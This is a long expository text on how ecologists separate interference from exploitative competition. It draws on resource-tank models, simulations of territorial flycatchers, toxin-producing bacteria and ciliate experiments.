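In the tank, when species 2 grows by eating species 1, the two can coexist only if each victim yields at least 0.44 of a new individual of species 2. This is because b equals h multiplied by the yield per victim, and coexistence requires b to be above 0.0011 and h to be below 0.0025. If the yield is only 0.3, species 1 excludes species 2 when h is low, there is a priority effect when h is between about 0.0025 and 0.0037, and species 2 excludes species 1 when h is higher. The two never coexist at a balance that each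 can reach from rarity. The threshold of 0.44 is the number that species 2 reaches alone, 40, divided by the number that species 1 reaches alone, 90. If species 1 were an even better exploiter and so more numerous, species 2 could coexist with it while gaining less from each victim.

The worse exploiter survives because of what it gains from the better one, not because of the harm it does. If b is 0.0015 and h is zero, so that species 2 benefits from species 1 without hurting it directly, the two coexist at about 67 and 23 individuals. In *Positive interactions among competitors can produce species-rich communities*, Gross studied models of this kind, in which one competitor lowers another's death rate. For example, a plant may shelter seedlings of another species from heat and drought while competing with them for water. Gross compared these models with Amarasekare's and concluded that coexistence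 depends on the worse exploiter benefiting from the better one's presence, whether or not the better one is harmed.

Gross also ran simulations with 25 species competing for one resource. When species did not affect one another's death rates, the best exploiter always eliminated the rest. When species could either raise or lower one another's death rates, more than one species survived in 90 of 100 runs, with an average of 2.6 survivors. Further runs with only harmful or only helpful effects showed that the helpful ones caused the coexistence. In the two-species model, a slowly renewing resource can make both populations cycle repeatedly instead of staying in a stable balance, so passing both invasion tests does not guarantee steady numbers.

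Census data can hide a benefit of this sort. In the tank with b at 0.0015 and h at zero, each species has a smaller population than it would alone, so an observer who compared only population sizes would record plain competition. Gross makes the same point about classifying interactions by their net effect.

### How fast the loser declines

Interference can also speed up an exclusion that would have happened anyway. In the earlier tank without h or b, 90 individuals of species 1 cause species 2 to decline at 0.1 per unit of time just by eating. If each individual of species 1 also attacks species 2, lowering its growth rate by 0.01, the attacks add 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 to the rate of decline, which becomes 1.0. Species 2 then halves about every 0.7 units of time instead of every 7.

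Hunger alone could not reduce the halving time below about 3.5 units. Interference has no such limit, because it causes additional deaths as well as preventing births. According to Amarasekare's slides, a species that is both the prey and the worse exploiter also disappears "very quickly".

The tenfold difference applies only once species 1 is numerous. Suppose one individual of species 1 arrives among 40 of species 2, as in the original illustration. Without interference, species 2 took a little over 80 time units to fall to one individual. With interference at 0.01 per head, it takes about 35, and species 1 needs about the first 25 to catch up in numbers. Interference therefore makes the whole displacement a little more than twice as fast, and does most of its damage near the end. An observer who saw only the last stage might attribute the displacement entirely to the attacks, although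 species 1 first had to multiply by exploiting the resource better.

Aggression by the losing species has the opposite effect. With h at 0.002, an invading population of species 1 doubles about every 35 time units instead of every 7. The better exploiter still excludes the established species, but takes much longer to do so.

### What the results assume about mixing and numbers

These models assume that any individual can meet any other. Marva (2020) notes that the classical Lotka–Volterra model assumes the species are perfectly mixed and that each affects the other in proportion to its own numbers. The terms hN₂ and bN₁ in the tank model rest on the same two assumptions.

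Organisms mostly affect their neighbours, and a species that is rare in a whole forest may be common in one corner of it. Allstadt, Caraco and colleagues, in *Interference competition and invasion*, modelled plants that compete for open sites and can also raise each other's death rate, for instance through chemicals in the soil. Plants that interfere more spread less readily. Interference never helps a rare invader grow when the populations mix evenly, but it can help considerably when colonisation depends on who lives nearby, because a death next to an invader opens a site that the invader is well placed to fill. In both versions, interference helps protect an established species against invaders, unless it reduces that species' own spread too much.

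*Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition* reaches a different result with its microbe model, proving that weapons do not help a rare invader even in spatially structured environments. The disagreement probably depends on who benefits when a competitor is killed. A rare attacker gains little if the freed food or space is available to everyone, but if its own offspring can take it first, killing a neighbour brings a local gain, and costly interference starts to behave like the beneficial kind. Experiments with toxin-producing bacteria, summarised in *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution*, fit the second case, because the producers could invade from much lower numbers on a solid surface than in shaken liquid.

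Spatial structure may matter less where an attacker takes over its victim's place. Adler and Mosquera (2000), in *Is Space Necessary?*, modelled sites that hold one individual each, with short-lived species able to seize sites from longer-lived ones. A more aggressive species can invade if it gains sites by takeover faster than it loses them through its higher death rate. This condition resembles the one for b in the tank, where the gain from rivals must also cover a shortfall. They found matching conditions for coexistence in a well-mixed model of competing seeds, and concluded that the steepness of the trade-off between survival and fighting ability matters more than space. If a slightly higher death rate brings only a slight advantage in takeovers, the longest-lived species excludes all the others.

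Assuming that harm is proportional to numbers can overestimate or underestimate it. In the tank, an individual of species 2 does ten times as much total harm when it faces 90 rivals as when it faces 9. An animal that needs time for each fight could not keep that up, so a large population of victims would be safer than the model implies. A group that hunts or defends itself together might do more harm than the sum of its members acting alone. *An Extension of Two Species Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* (Ba, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2021) instead lets each species block the other's access to the resource, with each extra rival making less difference than the one before. This model can have two or even three stable outcomes under the same conditions, including more than one balance at which both species survive. The possibilities are then no longer limited to exclusion, coexistence at a single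 balance and a priority effect, and the invasion tests are not enough to predict the outcome.

The result that a rare aggressor cannot invade assumes that the invading group is small enough for its total harm to be negligible. The higher h is, the smaller that group must be. At h = 0.1 in the tank, without any gain from b, two individuals of species 2 are enough to displace 90 of species 1, though one would fail. The two cut the rival population quickly enough for the resource to recover before they die out themselves. The invasion test is a good guide for organisms that each do modest damage, but it is of little use for an attacker that can destroy much of an established population on arrival.

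Grether and Okamoto point to a wider mismatch between the models and nature. Amarasekare's model predicts that species cannot coexist if they defend territories against each other, because this aggression is a form of costly interference. Yet among the perching birds that breed in North America, roughly half of the pairs of closest relatives that live in the same region defend territories against each other. In some of these pairs, one species could be slowly excluding the other, but other pairs show signs of having evolved in response to each other, which suggests that they have lived together for many generations.

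## Models in which interference lets competitors coexist

Many bird species defend territories against one another and still live side by side, although Amarasekare's model predicts that such interference, which harms the species engaging in it, prevents coexistence. Grether and Okamoto responded to this mismatch with a simulation in which the birds can evolve. In models that predict exclusion, a species never changes how it treats its rival, but real animals can evolve to attack a rival species more readily or to look less like it.

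### Territorial birds that evolve

Grether and Okamoto based the simulation on two European songbirds, the collared flycatcher and the pied flycatcher, and took survival and breeding rates from published studies. The collared flycatcher is the better fighter, while the pied flycatcher is the better exploiter because more of its nestlings survive under the same conditions. The pied flycatcher also accepts poorer territories, so part of the habitat is a refuge where it can breed without competition from the collared flycatcher.

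At the start of each breeding season, males of both species look for good empty territories. Once these are full, pied males move into the refuge, and any male still without a territory enters one that another male already holds. Inherited traits determine what each male looks or sounds like and which other males he recognises as competitors. If neither male recognises the other, both stay and their broods share the food. The more the two species' diets overlap, the more nestlings they lose. If either male recognises the other, they fight and the loser leaves. Males that never gain a territory do not breed.

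The two species lived apart for the first 1,000 simulated years and then in contact for 9,000. Grether and Okamoto varied the overlap in diet, the share of refuge territories, the difference in fighting ability and how different the species looked when they met, which gave 4,536 combinations. They did 61,386 runs, about 14 per combination, and counted a run as coexistence if both species survived to the end.

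When the species fought equally well, they coexisted only if their diets overlapped little, and they then evolved until they no longer treated each other as rivals. If only one species survived, it was always the better exploiter. When the collared flycatcher had a large enough advantage in fights, the two could coexist even with identical diets, and with refuges making up as much as 85% of the territories.

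When the two species had similar diets, coexistence depended on whether collared males' ability to recognise pied males kept up with changes in the pied males' appearance. Pied males that looked less like rivals lost fewer territories, so their appearance evolved away from what collared males recognised. Collared males that still recognised them kept more food for their own broods, so recognition evolved in the same direction. If recognition fell too far behind, collared flycatchers shared their territories with a species that raised more young, and they usually died out. Recognition was more likely to fall behind if the species already looked so different at first contact that males recognised the other species only 25% of the time, rather than 85%.

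Coexistence was less common at intermediate overlap than at low or high overlap, because sharing a territory harmed collared flycatchers enough to exclude them in the long run, but natural selection was too weak to keep them recognising their rivals. When there was very little refuge habitat, the pied flycatcher was more at risk, because the collared flycatcher, the better fighter, could drive it from most of the places where it could breed.

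The tank model gives a different result because killing a rival in the tank leaves more food for everyone, so a rare attacker gains almost nothing. A male flycatcher that wins a fight keeps the food in his territory for his own brood, so fighting can benefit him even when his species is rare. Grether and Okamoto still call territoriality harmful to both species, because each would do better on average if the other were absent.

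Their main caveat is that the two species must be able to evolve in response to each other. Small populations often have little genetic variation, so a species that has lost much of its habitat may be unable to keep up with its rival. Interference could then drive it extinct even if its physical environment stayed the same. The simulation also does not show that evolution preserves any real pair of species. Grether and Okamoto suggest that learning could help the better fighter keep track of its rival, but it could also help the better exploiter avoid encounters.

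### Interference within a species

Interference within a species increases as the species becomes more common, because its members meet each other more often. This slows its population growth and leaves more of the resource for other species. Interference between species does the most harm to the rarer one, whose members mostly meet members of the other species.

The tank shows how this allows coexistence on a single resource. Suppose that neither species harms the other, but each individual lowers its own species' growth rate by s:

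dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(eaR − mᵢ − sNᵢ)

The subscript i stands for either species. A species that is present stops growing when

Nᵢ = ea(R − Rᵢ*)/s

Every species whose R* is below the current resource level can therefore persist. When s is 0.005, the resource settles at about 2.3, and there are about 27 individuals of species 1 and 7 of species 2. A third species with an R* of 2.2 could also invade, but one with an R* of 2.5 could not. Interference within species lets species with a wider range of R* values coexist, but some poor exploiters are still excluded.

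Kang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Intraspecific predator interference promotes biodiversity in ecosystems*, model the harm from interference as lost feeding time instead of extra deaths. Their consumers wander until they meet either food or each other. Two consumers that meet may fight or stare at each other, and neither feeds until they separate. If a species doubles in number, its members meet one another about twice as often and each has less time to feed.

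Kang and colleagues compared several versions of this model with two consumers and one resource, giving the consumers different death rates. Without encounters between consumers, the two could coexist only if their characteristics matched exactly. Encounters between species created a possible balance, but it was unstable, so one species always died out. Encounters within species produced a stable balance, and the species coexisted in much the same way when the model included both kinds of encounter.

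In larger simulations, hundreds of consumer species persisted on one resource, even with random births and deaths, although coexistence usually becomes harder as species are added. *A resource-based game theoretical approach for the paradox of the plankton* notes this difficulty in Lotka–Volterra models.

The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' comments alongside the paper. One reviewer considered the work technically sound but wrote that it did not change the basic intuition from older models, in which a species limits itself as it becomes common. The same reviewer pointed out that in the model, a prey animal being chased by one predator is unavailable to all others, which is not true of many real predators. Another reviewer thought more and better data could test the model but considered the results sufficient for a theoretical paper.

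Kang and colleagues also used simulations to reproduce the results of two laboratory experiments, with fruit flies and flour beetles, in which two species had lived together on one type of food. One of the beetle species averaged about 46 individuals in the experiment and 55 in the simulation. But they mostly chose their settings from plausible ranges, so the fit shows only that fighting within species could explain the results. They argue that this fighting is probably the most relevant cause in these two experiments, because the laboratory conditions excluded many of the alternatives. They accept that it is still hard to separate from other causes of coexistence in the wild.

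Ecologists call interference within a species mutual interference, and it can occur without aggression. *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude* gives its main finding in its title. For competitors to coexist, however, mutual interference must also be stronger than interference between species, and it often was not in the count of plant-eating insects described earlier.

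### First access to the resource

Aggression can also determine who feeds first. Qi and colleagues show that a species can live on another's leftovers if it has the lower R*. They call this a trade-off between R* and pre-emption, and suggest that it explains several patterns in animals. For example, large animals may drive smaller ones from food, while the smaller ones forage more efficiently. Fast-moving animals may reach food first but leave behind food that slower, more thorough feeders can use.

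When species 2 in the tank feeds first, it leaves enough food for 10 individuals of species 1. If the supply S doubles to 20, species 2 increases from 40 to 90 individuals but leaves no more food, so species 1 stays at 10. A richer habitat therefore benefits only the species that feeds first.

The second species also needs a substantial advantage in R*. If the first feeder had an R* of 1.1 instead of 2, the tank would support only one individual of species 1, and a single accident could wipe out its population. Qi and colleagues expect the trade-off to matter more between very different organisms, such as trees and herbs, than between closely related species, whose R* values are unlikely to differ much.

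Taking food first harms the other species less than attacking it wherever it goes. If species 2 also attacked species 1 at the leftovers, with the strength needed to keep it out of the original tank, species 1 would die out despite its lower R*.

This rule applies only when the first feeder has complete priority. In a later version of the work, Qi and colleagues also considered partial pre-emption, in which the second species can take some of what the first needs. In that case, the trade-off was still necessary for coexistence but no longer sufficient. Without the trade-off, pre-emption can also reduce diversity. For example, short grassland plants often need more light than their taller neighbours let through, so they disappear when competition for light becomes more important than competition underground.

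Adler, LeBrun and Feener (2007) tested for a similar trade-off in ants, among which some species find food quickly and others arrive later but can take it over by fighting. They found a consistent trade-off between discovery and dominance for only one type of bait. Dominance was a matter of degree and depended partly on the presence of specialist parasitoids, insects whose young develop inside the ants and kill them. Models that included such complications correctly predicted that five of the six most abundant species would coexist, but not how common each would be.

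### Hawks, Doves and R*

The Hawk–Dove game is a standard model of the evolution of fighting. Animals meet in pairs over an item of food. Hawks fight any opponent that does not give way, while Doves give way to Hawks and share with other Doves. Hawks do well when they are rare because they take food from Doves without a fight, but when they are common they mostly injure one another.

The original game treats the amount of food as fixed, so it cannot show how one species harms another by eating the food they share. *The Interaction Between Exploitative and Interference Competition* (Smith and Masel, 2023) combines this kind of contest with R* to examine the limits of the rule that the species with the lowest R* wins.

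An invented example shows how interference and exploitation can interact. Suppose one species consists of Hawks and the other of Doves. Each item of food is worth 2 units, and the loser of a fight between Hawks suffers an injury that subtracts 8. A Hawk gets 2 units from meeting a Dove but loses 3 on average when it meets another Hawk. When two Doves meet, each gets 1 unit. Each Dove also gets an extra 0.5 units because Doves are better at exploiting the food.

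A rare Hawk gets 2 units while the Doves around it average 1.5, so Hawks increase. A rare Dove gets no food when it meets Hawks but keeps the 0.5 from its advantage in exploitation, while Hawks lose an average of 3, so Doves can also increase from rarity. The two balance when Hawks make up about one-eighth of the population. If the Doves' advantage in exploitation exceeded 1 unit, even a rare Hawk would do worse than the Doves around it, and the Hawk species would disappear.

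Coexistence is harder when fights do little harm. If an injury takes away only 1 unit, Hawks average 0.5 units among themselves, so Doves need an advantage of more than 0.5 units to persist. If their advantage exceeds 1 unit, they exclude the Hawks. But in some versions of the game with limited food, Doves die out however much Hawks harm one another.

### How many species a trade-off can support

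A trade-off that lets two species coexist may not let many do so. In 1994, Tilman showed that any number of species could in theory share a patchy habitat if the stronger competitors were worse in some other respect. Adler and Mosquera traced this result to the earlier models' assumption that a species with a slightly higher death rate than its neighbour could take over the neighbour's sites as quickly as one with a much higher death rate.

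They replaced this sudden jump with a smooth curve, so that a slightly shorter-lived species was only slightly better at takeovers. To invade, a competitor whose death rate is 0.1 higher than the longest-lived species' must then gain sites by takeover at a rate above 0.1. The slope of the curve is this gain divided by the extra death rate, so a second species can survive only if the slope is above 1.

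In Adler and Mosquera's simulations, smooth curves with slopes between 1 and about 2 supported two species. A third could persist at slopes between about 2 and 2.8, and more could persist at steeper slopes. A curve with a slight mathematical irregularity at its starting point supported many species as soon as the slope passed 1, although the two kinds of curve looked almost identical. Adler and Mosquera doubt that anyone could detect that irregularity in field data. They also expect chance differences between sites to smooth the curve in nature, so this trade-off alone should usually support only a few species.

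One proposed test is to compare species with similar death rates and measure how often each takes over the other's sites. Showing that better fighters live shorter lives would not be enough, because the number of species that can coexist depends on how much fighting ability a species gains for each increase in its death rate.

### When interference protects the rarer species

Whether interference leads to coexistence or exclusion depends partly on whether the aggressor also harms its own species. In the tank, an established population of species 2 can keep out species 1 if each of its members lowers species 1's growth rate by more than 0.0025. If each member also lowers its own species' growth rate by 0.005, the population settles at about 22 individuals instead of 40, and the resource level settles at about 3.1. To keep species 1 out, each member must then lower species 1's growth rate by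 about 0.0095, almost four times as much as before.

A refuge can protect a species that cannot withstand attack. A second tank with a supply of only 1.5 would support 5 individuals of species 1, but species 2 could not live there because its R* is 2. Species 2 can then hold the rich tank by aggression while species 1 persists in the poor one. The refuge protects only the better exploiter, though. If species 2 loses the rich tank, it still cannot return there from small numbers. The flycatcher simulation avoids this problem because even a rare male can win a territory and keep its food.

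Separate places can help even if none of them is a refuge. Wittmann and Fukami (2018), in *Eco-Evolutionary Buffering*, modelled two species in a landscape of identical patches, each with room for k individuals. The species poison or otherwise harm each other within a patch. Some members of each species have an inherited resistance, which lowers their fitness by an amount c. If d is the harm a sensitive individual would suffer in a patch full of the other species, and resistance is complete, a rare species can invade when

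k < d/c

With d at 0.5 and c at 0.05, the patches must hold fewer than 10 individuals. A resistant newcomer bears the full disadvantage of resistance, but in a small patch it makes up a large part of each neighbour's surroundings and so harms each of them considerably. In a large patch, it harms each neighbour too little to make up for that disadvantage.

Evolution keeps this advantage available to whichever species is rare. As a species becomes common, its members meet the other species less often, and natural selection favours individuals that avoid the burden of resistance. The common species then becomes vulnerable to resistant members of the rare one. Wittmann and Fukami show that without genetic variation within each species, neither could invade the other. Their model and the flycatcher simulation share a weakness, since both depend on inherited differences that a shrinking population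 may lose.

Evolution may also act too slowly to allow coexistence. In a review of studies on how interference affects species' ranges, Patterson and Drury write that mating and territorial fights between species can prevent coexistence or cause local extinction even when the two species do not compete for resources. Natural selection should eventually make such species ignore each other, but one may disappear from the area first.

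## Laboratory experiments that tell the two apart

A modeller can remove interference by setting one term to zero, but an experimenter needs a practical way to do it. This is easier with microbes than with gerbils or birds, because microbes go through many generations in a few days and the experimenter controls their food and how thoroughly they mix.

### Designs that isolate one kind of harm

One approach is to grow each species alone, measure its R* and predict which will win when they grow together. No rival is present during the measurements, so the prediction is based on resource use alone. If the species with the lower R* wins from any starting ratio, exploitative competition is enough to explain the result. If it loses, or wins only with a head start, the researcher has to look for interference or for a second resource that the measurements missed.

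Members of the same species can interfere with each other, which complicates the measurement. In the tank model, a species whose members harmed one another left more of the resource than it needed to break even. A crowded culture could do the same, so a researcher who measured only the remaining resource could mistake an aggressive species for a poor exploiter. Calculating R* from the growth of sparse cultures reduces this problem.

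Another test is to add food and see whether the harm persists. In a long experiment the winner may multiply and eat the extra food, so the test works best over a short period. It also assumes that food has no effect on fighting, which is often false for bacteria. According to *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community* (2014), nutrient shortage is one of the main triggers of antibiotic production in many species. Feeding such bacteria could stop them from poisoning their neighbours, whose recovery would look like relief from hunger.

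Researchers can also let two populations share a medium without touching. *The effects of chemical interactions and culture history* describes a device with two parallel rows of 85 tiny chambers. Slits 200 nanometres deep connect the rows, letting dissolved molecules through but not bacteria. Such a barrier prevents competition for space and killing by contact. It does not show whether one population harms the other by using up nutrients or by releasing toxins, because dissolved toxins pass through as easily as nutrients.

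To isolate the effect of a toxin, a researcher can grow a sensitive strain beside a strain that produces the toxin and, separately, beside an otherwise identical strain that doesn't. Any extra decline beside the producer is due to the toxin. The comparison is less clean if making the toxin slows growth, since the strain without it would then also be better at exploiting the shared resource. *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between the burden of making the toxin and the benefit of eliminating competitors. Including a strain that is immune to the toxin helps, because the producer can harm it only by consuming the shared resource.

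### Predicting the winner from separate cultures

In *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition*, Hansen and Hubbell (1980) tested the R* rule with bacteria in a chemostat, a real version of the tank, in which fresh medium flows in while old medium and cells flow out at the same rate. The bacteria could not make the amino acid tryptophan, so its supply limited their growth.

Growth in these cultures levels off when the nutrient is plentiful, so the formula for R* differs slightly from the earlier one:

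R* = KD / (r − D)

Here r is the maximum growth rate, and K is the nutrient concentration at which a population grows at half that rate. D is the flow rate, which replaces the death rate because cells wash out of the vessel. Hansen and Hubbell measured r and K for each strain on its own and then grew the strains in pairs. They set D at 0.06 per hour for the pair of species and 0.075 for the pair of *E. coli* strains.

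| Competitors | K (micrograms per litre) | r (per hour) | R* (micrograms per litre) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 3.0 and 310 | 0.81 and 0.91 | 0.24 and 21.9 | *E. coli* won |
| *E. coli* strains A and B | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.68 and 0.96 | 0.20 and 0.14 | B won |
| The same strains, with an antibiotic that slows B | 1.6 and 0.9 | 0.68 and 0.41 | 0.20 and 0.20 | Both persisted |

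*Pseudomonas* had the higher maximum growth rate but lost to *E. coli*, as the R* rule predicts. But the R* of *Pseudomonas* was about 90 times that of *E. coli*, so *E. coli* might well have won even if *Pseudomonas* had poisoned it a little. A correct prediction is weak evidence against interference when one species is so much better at exploiting the resource.

The tie between strains A and B is a more sensitive test of interference. When two species have the same R*, one that harms the other even slightly gains an advantage, whatever the starting numbers. Both strains persisted for as long as the experiment ran, so neither can have done the other much direct harm. The antibiotic does not count as interference, because the experimenters added it and its concentration did not depend on the number of rivals.

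Tilman and two colleagues tested the same rule with diatoms, algae with silica shells. In *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981), they grew *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna* separately at different temperatures and measured how silicate limited the growth of each. *Synedra* had a K of about 5.0 micromoles per litre from 8 to 24°C, but its maximum growth rate rose from 0.16 per day at 8°C to 0.75 at 13°C and above. *Asterionella* had a K of 2.1 up to 13°C and 10 at 24°C, while its maximum growth rate fell from 0.8 to 0.66 per day.

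Assuming a loss rate of 0.1 per day, the formula gives an R* at 13°C of about 0.3 micromoles per litre for *Asterionella* and 0.8 for *Synedra*. At 24°C, R* is still 0.8 for *Synedra* but rises to 1.8 for *Asterionella*. This calculation leaves out the minimum silicate level for growth, which the researchers included in their own model. They correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20°C and that *Synedra* would win above 20°C.

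At 20°C the two species' silicate requirements did not differ significantly, yet *Synedra* displaced *Asterionella* from every starting ratio. *Synedra* may have had a slightly lower R* that the measurements were too coarse to detect. Weak interference by *Synedra* would have given the same result, because when the species have equal R*, even slight harm to one of them is enough to decide the outcome. The counts cannot distinguish these explanations, but the outcomes at other temperatures make a small difference in R* more plausible, since the advantage was shifting from one species to the other at about 20°C.

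Burson and colleagues (2019) grew a mixed community of North Sea phytoplankton with either nitrogen or phosphorus in short supply. When nitrogen was scarce, the tiny cyanobacterium *Cyanobium* won. When phosphorus was scarce, it and the alga *Nannochloropsis* persisted in equal numbers. They then grew the two species separately and found that *Cyanobium* drew nitrogen down further than *Nannochloropsis* did, while their phosphorus requirements were nearly identical. They measured these requirements after seeing which species won in the mixture, so they were explaining the outcome rather than predicting it. Still, if one species had strongly poisoned the other, the two would not have stayed equal in number under phosphorus shortage.

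### Toxin-producing bacteria in liquid and in agar

More than a century ago, the microbiologist André Gratia found that some strains of *E. coli* release a substance that stops others from growing. Biologists now call such protein toxins colicins, and *ABPs* (2026), a review of bacterial toxins, traces their study back to his discovery. Colicins suit experiments on interference because the strains that make them and the strains sensitive to them can belong to the same species and eat the same food.

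In *Structured habitats and the evolution of anticompetitor toxins in bacteria*, Chao and Levin (1981) grew *E. coli* that produce the toxin colicin together with a sensitive strain in liquid. The producers had an advantage only when they started at more than about 2% of the population. Below that frequency, they released too little colicin to make up for their slower growth. In soft agar, a gel that keeps cells in place, the producers had the advantage even when they started out rare.

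The result in liquid is the priority effect that the models predict when interfering makes a species a poorer exploiter. It also gives some idea of how strong the colicin was. In the tank model, species 2 needs an h above 0.0025 to keep the better exploiter out once species 2 is established. Doubling h halves the share of the population at which the two species balance, so a share of 2% corresponds to an h of 0.125, 50 times the minimum. The comparison is only rough, because colicin can linger in the medium after the cell that made it is gone, and the tank model doesn't include this delay.

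Chao and Levin explained the difference between liquid and agar by which cells get the nutrients that a killed sensitive cell would have used. In a stirred liquid, every surviving cell can use them. If producers make up 1% of the population, they get only about 1% of these nutrients, and nearly all the rest goes to the sensitive strain. In agar, each cell grows into a colony that stays in place. Colicin spreads outward from a producer colony and kills the sensitive cells around it, which leaves the nearby nutrients to that colony.

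A rare producer in agar therefore only has to clear the space around itself, rather than change conditions throughout the habitat. It can do this no matter how many sensitive cells there are elsewhere.

Spatial structure can also protect sensitive strains. *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions* (2019) notes that producers lose some of their advantage at low density, probably because their toxins reach fewer competitors. They also lose some when each strain grows in separate clumps, because only the cells at the edge of a clump are exposed to the toxins. Sensitive strains can then survive and sometimes win.

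*Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* (2021) tested the effect of clumping at a much smaller scale. The researchers printed droplets of bacteria in fixed patterns to control how finely colicin producers and sensitive strains were interspersed. Producers largely eliminated the sensitive strains in well-mixed patterns, but when producers and sensitive strains were side by side, many sensitive cells survived away from the boundary.

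These results make sense if a rare producer needs both sensitive cells within reach and first access to the food they leave. In a stirred culture, producers can reach sensitive cells, but they share the food with every other cell. When cells grow in separate clumps, the food stays nearby, but most of the sensitive cells are out of range. The producers in Chao and Levin's agar met both conditions because their colonies grew among sensitive ones.

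### Crowding and a fourfold difference in food

Holdridge, Cuellar‐Gempeler and terHorst (2016), in *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density*, tested whether extra food matters less as a population becomes more crowded. They studied competition within a single species of *Colpidium*, a bacteria-eating ciliate from the water-filled leaves of pitcher plants in Florida.

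Holdridge and colleagues set up 100 tubes, each with 30 ml of water and bacteria, and added either 3 or 12 mg of freeze-dried bloodworms to feed the bacteria. The tubes started with about 0, 26, 77, 132 or 263 *Colpidium* per millilitre. The researchers counted the cells again after 72 hours, but had to discard 23 tubes because of contamination. *Colpidium* grew more slowly in crowded tubes. Extra food sped up its growth a lot at low density but very little at high density.

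To estimate how much of the competition was interference, they fitted an equation for how much each individual eats:

food eaten per individual = aRCᵐ / (1 + aTRCᵐ)

R is the amount of food, C is the density of consumers, a measures how well a consumer finds food, and T is the time a consumer spends on each item. The exponent m measures interference. When m is 0, crowding affects feeding only if it reduces R. When m is −1, feeding depends on the amount of food per consumer, so doubling the number of consumers has the same effect as halving the food.

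The average value of m went from −0.24 at low density to −1.03 at high density. Doubling the population reduces the effective food supply by about 15% at the first value and by about half at the second. Density explained roughly 28% of the variation in m, and the amount of food had no significant effect. Holdridge and colleagues concluded that competition shifted from exploitation to interference as density rose. They suggest that the interference was passive, because crowded *Colpidium* bump into one another and form mats on surfaces where bacteria probably gather, which may block others from feeding there.

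Counting the bacteria would have made the result stronger. The calculation assumes that the food did not run down much in 72 hours, but if it did, exploitation alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a poor tube holds enough food for 100 new *Colpidium* per millilitre and a rich one enough for 400. If 26 cells share this food, each produces about 4 new cells in the poor tube and 15 in the rich one. If 263 cells share it, each produces about 0.4 in the poor tube and 1.5 in the rich one. The extra food then makes a much smaller difference per cell at high density, even without interference. Dividing a fixed stock of food would also push the estimate of m towards −1.

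Holdridge and colleagues argue that food depletion was unlikely, because an earlier experiment with a related *Colpidium* under similar conditions found significant depletion only at about 192 hours. That makes interference the more likely explanation, but food runs out sooner when more animals are eating it, and some of these tubes started out crowded. Food quality may also have differed. Richer tubes contained fewer types of bacteria, and Holdridge and colleagues accept that the proportion *Colpidium* could eat may have changed.

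If the shift is real and also occurs between species, a newcomer to a crowded habitat could face interference from the start, even while it is rare. Adding food would then do little to help it. In an empty habitat, the same two species might compete almost entirely by exploitation until both became numerous.

### Two ciliates that divide their food

The Lotka–Volterra coefficients for *Colpidium* and *Paramecium* did not match their R* values, so the researchers suspected interference. *Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function* gives further grounds for that suspicion. The researchers grew the two species separately and together on one kind of bacterium, adding fresh bacteria every two or three days. Both species persisted in the mixed cultures, and their numbers became steady between days 8 and 14.

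*Paramecium*, the larger of the two, ate larger bacteria. By day 10, the bacteria left in its cultures were significantly smaller than those left by *Colpidium*, by about 1 micrometre on average. Two species that eat different parts of the food supply should together use more of it than either could alone, so the mixed cultures should have contained more living material, but they did not. They also used no more oxygen than the single-species cultures and left about as many bacteria as *Colpidium* did alone.

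The researchers calculated the competition coefficients from the final volumes of living cells. For *Colpidium*, they subtracted its volume in the mixture from its volume alone, then divided the result by the volume of *Paramecium* present. *Colpidium*'s volume was about 58% lower in the mixture than alone, which gave a coefficient of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5). A species that ate partly different food should have had a coefficient below 1. The researchers suggest that interference raised the coefficient by reducing how much both species ate.

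This inference rests on the absence of an expected gain, not on direct measurements of interference, and the researchers offer other explanations. If the two ciliates ate bacteria of different sizes, the usable food might increase by too little for the experiment to detect. Eating small bacteria might also leave fewer to grow large, and eating large ones might leave fewer to divide. Each ciliate would then reduce the other's food even though they ate different sizes. This exploitation would raise the coefficient just as interference does.

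A comparison with seven earlier cases of coexistence between protists, the broad group that includes ciliates, does not settle the matter. In four of the eight cases, including this one, the mixture contained no more living material than the single-species cultures. In three others, at least one species did better with its competitor than alone, which suggests that the two helped each other in some way. To identify interference, a researcher would have to measure how fast each ciliate feeds at a fixed density of bacteria, with and without the other species. If feeding slows when the other species is present, the cause must be something other than depletion.

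### How containers shape the results

The choice of container can favour one mechanism. A stirred chemostat favours exploitation because it has no feeding place to defend and its outflow carries toxins away. Soft agar favours interference because it keeps both the toxin and the food it frees near the cell that produced the toxin. Hansen and Hubbell showed that resource drawdown can exclude a competitor by itself, and Chao and Levin showed that a toxin can defeat a faster-growing strain, but neither experiment measured how often these outcomes occur in a lake or a gut.

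Closed containers also fix the starting numbers and prevent later arrivals. If producers need to exceed 2% in a mixed culture, a single introduction below that level fails. In nature, producers may arrive repeatedly, and a group may eventually land where there are few sensitive cells and become common there. The losing strain may also return from elsewhere.

The experiments were also short. Seventy-two hours was enough to see *Colpidium* growth slow but not to see whether crowding changed which species survived. The mixture with *Paramecium* held steady for only about six days, which could have been the early stage of one species very slowly excluding another with nearly the same R*.

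Microbes also lack most of the ways animals respond to a threat. A starving bacterium may start to make a toxin, but it does not learn which neighbours are dangerous or hide until they leave. A researcher can count the cells that colicin kills, but a gerbil that misses a meal because it stays in its burrow to avoid a larger rival leaves no wound or missing seed to measure.

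## Field experiments and long-term records of displacement

Field researchers usually remove one species, or fence it out, and see how the other responds. They can rarely hold the food supply constant or put up a barrier that blocks only interference or only exploitation. Where one species is spreading into another's range, they can also track the resident species' decline for decades.

By the early 1980s, ecologists had done enough of these experiments for Schoener to survey more than 150 studies. Davidson (1985) reports in *An Experimental Study of Diffuse Competition in Harvester Ants* that Schoener found exploitation, interference or both in 90% of the studies and in 76% of the species they covered, and that the two kinds appeared about equally often. The figure for species is probably lower because a study of several species counted as positive if any one of them showed competition.

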